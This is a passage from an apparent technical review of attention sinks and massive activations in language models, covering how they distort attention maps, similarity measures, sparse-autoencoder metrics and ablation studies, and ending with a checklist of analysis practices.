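$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j).$$

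The factors in a token's contribution weight are the attention weight, the relative norm and the alignment with the output, measured by the cosine. If the cosine is negative, the contribution weight is negative and the token's contribution opposes the output. To compare heads, Cunningham and Cirone replace $o_i$ in the formula with the summed output of all heads in the layer.

Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.8 and two ordinary tokens 0.1 each, and their value vectors lie on one line, at −0.5, 10 and 4. Multiplying each value by its weight gives −0.4, 1 and 0.4, which sum to 1. The sink receives 80 percent of the attention, but its contribution weight is −0.4.

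In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token had an average attention weight of 0.708 and an average contribution weight of 0.142. The paper gives the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so one set may be a copying error. The average contribution weight understates the token's influence because positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

Attention weight alone accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in the first token's contribution weight, compared with 45 percent for later tokens. Multiplying attention weight by alignment raised the figure for later tokens to 83 percent. Attention maps are therefore least informative about the first token, which receives the most attention.

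### Testing the measure by removing tokens

Cunningham and Cirone ranked the tokens in every head, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero, and measured perplexity. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, while removing the bottom tokens should raise it only a little. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ranking by the size of the contribution weight worked better than ranking by attention weight, whether or not the attention weight was corrected for the length of the value vector. The advantage was largest when the ranking also took direction into account.

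These tests protected sinks from removal. When Cunningham and Cirone lifted the protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. The test favors the measure whose top tokens do the most harm when removed, so this result would count in favor of attention weight. Cunningham and Cirone instead conclude that attention weight overrates sinks. Their conclusion is reasonable if importance means carrying content, but then the test depends on deciding beforehand which tokens have content.

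### Sinks that oppose other tokens

The sink's value vector also tends to point away from those of ordinary tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, its cosine similarity with them was about −0.2, while theirs with one another was about 0.2. Attending to the sink therefore subtracts a little of the component that the ordinary tokens' value vectors share.

Let the sink have attention weight $\alpha$ and value vector $s$, and let $w$ be the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their attention. The output is $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)w$, and its squared length is

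$$\alpha^2\lVert s\rVert^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,s\cdot w+(1-\alpha)^2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Suppose that ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.2. With the cosines above, an even average of many ordinary vectors has length about 0.45, and $s\cdot w$ is −0.04. The output is then shortest at $\alpha=0.75$, where its length is 0.14, compared with 0.2 if the sink took all the attention. A head can therefore be closest to a no-op when some attention still goes to ordinary tokens.

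Cunningham and Cirone attribute this minimum to the opposition between the vectors. Opposition deepens the minimum, but there would be one without it. If $s$ and $w$ were at right angles, the output would still be shortest below full attention, at $\alpha=0.83$, with a length of 0.18.

Shortening the sink's value vector in the layers with strong sinks raised perplexity steadily as the vector approached zero. This is good evidence that the model uses the small vector and not just the attention the sink absorbs. The vector's purpose is less clear. Cunningham and Cirone propose that it cancels drift from many weakly attended tokens, because without it the short head outputs all pointed in roughly the same direction as ordinary value vectors. But that result is almost unavoidable, since without the sink's vector each output is a weighted sum of the ordinary ones.

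### Distorted similarity

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether a model represents two tokens similarly, but one large coordinate can determine the result. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, it is 0.

This problem is older than the term "massive activation". According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between contextual word embeddings.

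The distortion depends on how many tokens have the large coordinate. Outlier features can make most pairs of tokens look alike, while massive activations do this only for the few tokens that have them.

Subtracting the average vector, a common remedy, can spread the distortion to ordinary tokens. Suppose one token in 100 has a first coordinate of 1,000 and the others have 0. The average is 10, so subtracting it leaves every ordinary token with −10 in that coordinate. If the other coordinates average zero, two ordinary tokens that were (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) become (−10, 1, 0) and (−10, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.99. Subtracting the average works well for a coordinate that is similar on all tokens, and leaving tokens with massive activations out of the average avoids this distortion.

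### Sparse autoencoders and the first token

A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector in the residual stream by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, corresponds to something meaningful. They often judge an autoencoder by how much of the vectors' variance it reproduces.

Massive activations can make this score almost meaningless. In the middle layers of ten language models, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. If its share is $w$ and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained fractions of the variance satisfy

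$$U_{\text{total}}\approx(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}},$$

where $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside that direction. With $w=0.99$, an autoencoder that reproduced the main direction and nothing else would explain 99 percent of the variance. In Qwen2.5 7B, autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance while leaving 33 percent of the rest unexplained.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this problem in *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. They excluded BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens from both training and evaluation.

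They do not explain why they left out the BOS token. But for autoencoders trained on a chat model, they left out the fixed tokens that open the user's turn because those tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document. Both reasons also apply to BOS. Training minimizes squared error, so for the same relative error, a vector 100 times as long as usual adds 10,000 times as much to the loss. A vector that never changes also gives the autoencoder no variation to learn.

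In the released Gemma Scope autoencoders, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the main direction was typically only 2 to 5 percent higher than the total unexplained fraction. In the later Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice as high.

Researchers can exclude the BOS token from their analysis while keeping it in the model's input. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 2 2B and 9B only when the input included BOS, but all the Gemma models they tested predicted text worse without it. An analyst who dropped BOS from the input would therefore study a model in an unusual state. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) takes the safer approach of starting every document with BOS and then discarding the vectors at that position.

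### Damage after a deletion

Interpretability researchers often delete part of a model and infer what that part does from the damage. This easily leads to a wrong conclusion when the part is an attention sink. Many heads use the same token to stay inactive, so deleting it disturbs all of them, even if the token held no information about the text. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's performance on mathematics problems collapsed when Rulli and colleagues blocked its sinks, but this does not show that the sinks contained information about the problems.

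The result also depends on how the sink is deleted. Blocking attention to a sink shifts that attention to other tokens, while setting its value vector to zero removes the constant vector that the sink may add. Replacing the value vector with its average over many texts avoids both effects, so it is the best of the three for testing whether the sink carries information specific to the text. For a BOS token in first position, the replacement would change nothing because the value vector is the same in every text.

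Deleting the first token's value vector in the earliest layers also removes that token's entire attention output there, because it attends only to itself. This could stop its massive activations from forming and so destroy the sink in later layers. It may partly explain the immediate collapse that Cunningham and Cirone observed, if their method also removed the first token's value vectors in those layers.

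Sparse autoencoders can produce a similar error. To rank features by importance, researchers set each to zero and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 vectors with different random seeds. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one autoencoder had no close match in another. Of 50 features chosen at random from the most affected models, only 19 to 27 would have had no match.

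An autoencoder can build the main direction from several features that each point only partly along it. For example, two features that contribute (5, 5) and (5, −5) add up to the vector (10, 0). If an analyst deletes the second feature, the result is (5, 5). The second coordinate rises from 0 to 5 because the deleted feature no longer cancels the first one's contribution. Another autoencoder could use a different pair of features for the same vector.

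Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the main direction. In four models, this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole feature. When they removed the main direction before training and added it back to the autoencoder's output, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 features recurred across seeds in the affected models.

Interventions can also create new artifacts. Zhang and colleagues' edit to the attention keys lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B from 68 to 61 percent, although visual sinks received only 12 percent of the model's in-image attention. In an early layer, the edit had moved some ordinary keys to the median, which created a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times as much attention as it would have under an even split. When the first quarter of the layers was left unedited, accuracy was 65 percent, close to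 the 66 percent in a second unedited run.

### Training a model to attend less

Sinks would be less of a problem for analysts if heads attended only to tokens they needed. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training existing models toward this goal. They gave each pair of tokens in each head a gate $A_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1, so that a head's output becomes

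$$o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad P(A_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j).$$

Training then minimized the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss close to its original value. In GPT-2, only 0.22 percent of the gates stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

In the original GPT-2, attention to the BOS token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, it is mostly limited to the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 onward. This fits the no-op argument, because the gates act after the softmax and can close completely.

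The softmax may still favor the BOS token, however. A closed gate hides the token's attention weight without redistributing it to other tokens. If BOS has a weight of 0.9 and its gate is closed, the other tokens still share only 0.1, so the sink still scales down their contributions. Measuring the weights before gating would show whether this happens.

The sparse GPT-2 was easier to analyze. On a task that required copying a letter from earlier in the text, 9 heads accounted for 90 percent of its preference for the correct answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. But on two other tasks, the two models shared only about 40 to 50 percent of their most important heads, so an explanation of the sparse model may be wrong for the original.

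### Dismissing a sink that matters

Researchers who know about sinks can wrongly discard them as noise. In Gemma 4, this would remove the tokens that contribute most to the attention output in many layers.

A token with a low contribution weight may still be necessary. Qwen3 8B has several sinks, and most of the measures that Cunningham and Cirone compared ranked some of them among the least important tokens. When the researchers allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the lowest-ranked tokens therefore harmed this model early on, while models with a single sink remained stable.

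The amount of attention a sink receives can be informative even if the token itself holds no information. When a head becomes active, attention moves from the sink to other tokens. An analyst who deletes the sink from the attention map and rescales the other weights to sum to 1 loses this signal, because the rescaled map looks the same whether the sink had taken 3 percent of the attention or 97 percent.

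Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, tried to use this signal to protect chat models from fine-tuning on harmful data. For each head, they measured the average attention to the sink while the model processed harmful answers, and subtracted the same average for refusals. During fine-tuning, they penalized heads where the difference was positive. Compared with six earlier defenses, this lowered the rate of harmful responses by an average of 5.5 to 11.4 percent.

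The result suggests that sink strength is related to what a model is doing, but the explanation is uncertain. About half the heads had a positive difference and half a negative one, a split that random variation could also produce. Liu and colleagues also report in one place that switching off the heads with positive differences made harmful responses rarer, and in another that it made them more common. The penalty may work for reasons that have little to do with the sink token.

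### Checks for an analyst

1. Find the sinks before interpreting an attention map. Repeat the measurement with an unrelated question or text and see which tokens stay on top. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, 73 to 92 percent of the late-layer sinks found with either prompt appeared with both. In a language model, also calculate how much attention the first token would get if every head spread its attention evenly.

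2. Report contribution weights alongside attention weights. Keep their signs and show individual heads as well as averages, since positive and negative contributions can cancel.

3. Keep BOS in the input if the model's training included it, but leave its position out of averages, similarity measures and autoencoder training. Then look for other unusually long vectors. Leaving out the first position lowered the main direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remained 99.7 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. A limit on vector length can catch the remaining tokens. In a set of released Qwen autoencoders, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the main direction was about 99 times the total. When they dropped vectors longer than five times the median, about 0.8 percent of the total, the two fractions were nearly equal. Limits of 10 and 20 times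 the median worked equally well.

4. Calculate similarity and explained variance with and without the largest coordinates or the first principal component. If a conclusion holds only with them, it is probably about the sink. When ranking autoencoder features, exclude those whose squared cosine with the main direction is 0.01 or more, and repeat the ranking with another random seed. In GPT-2, this exclusion raised the share of top features that recurred across seeds from about 6 to 77.5 percent without any retraining.

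5. If deleting a token does damage, replace its value vector with the corresponding one from another text. If the replacement is harmless, the damage came from losing something constant. Delete a few ordinary tokens for comparison, and check the attention weights after each intervention for new sinks.

6. Before discarding a sink, measure the length of its contribution relative to the head's whole output, in the model and layers under study. Also compare the sink's attention weight between the conditions of the experiment. If it differs, record it as a result, because it may show which heads became active.
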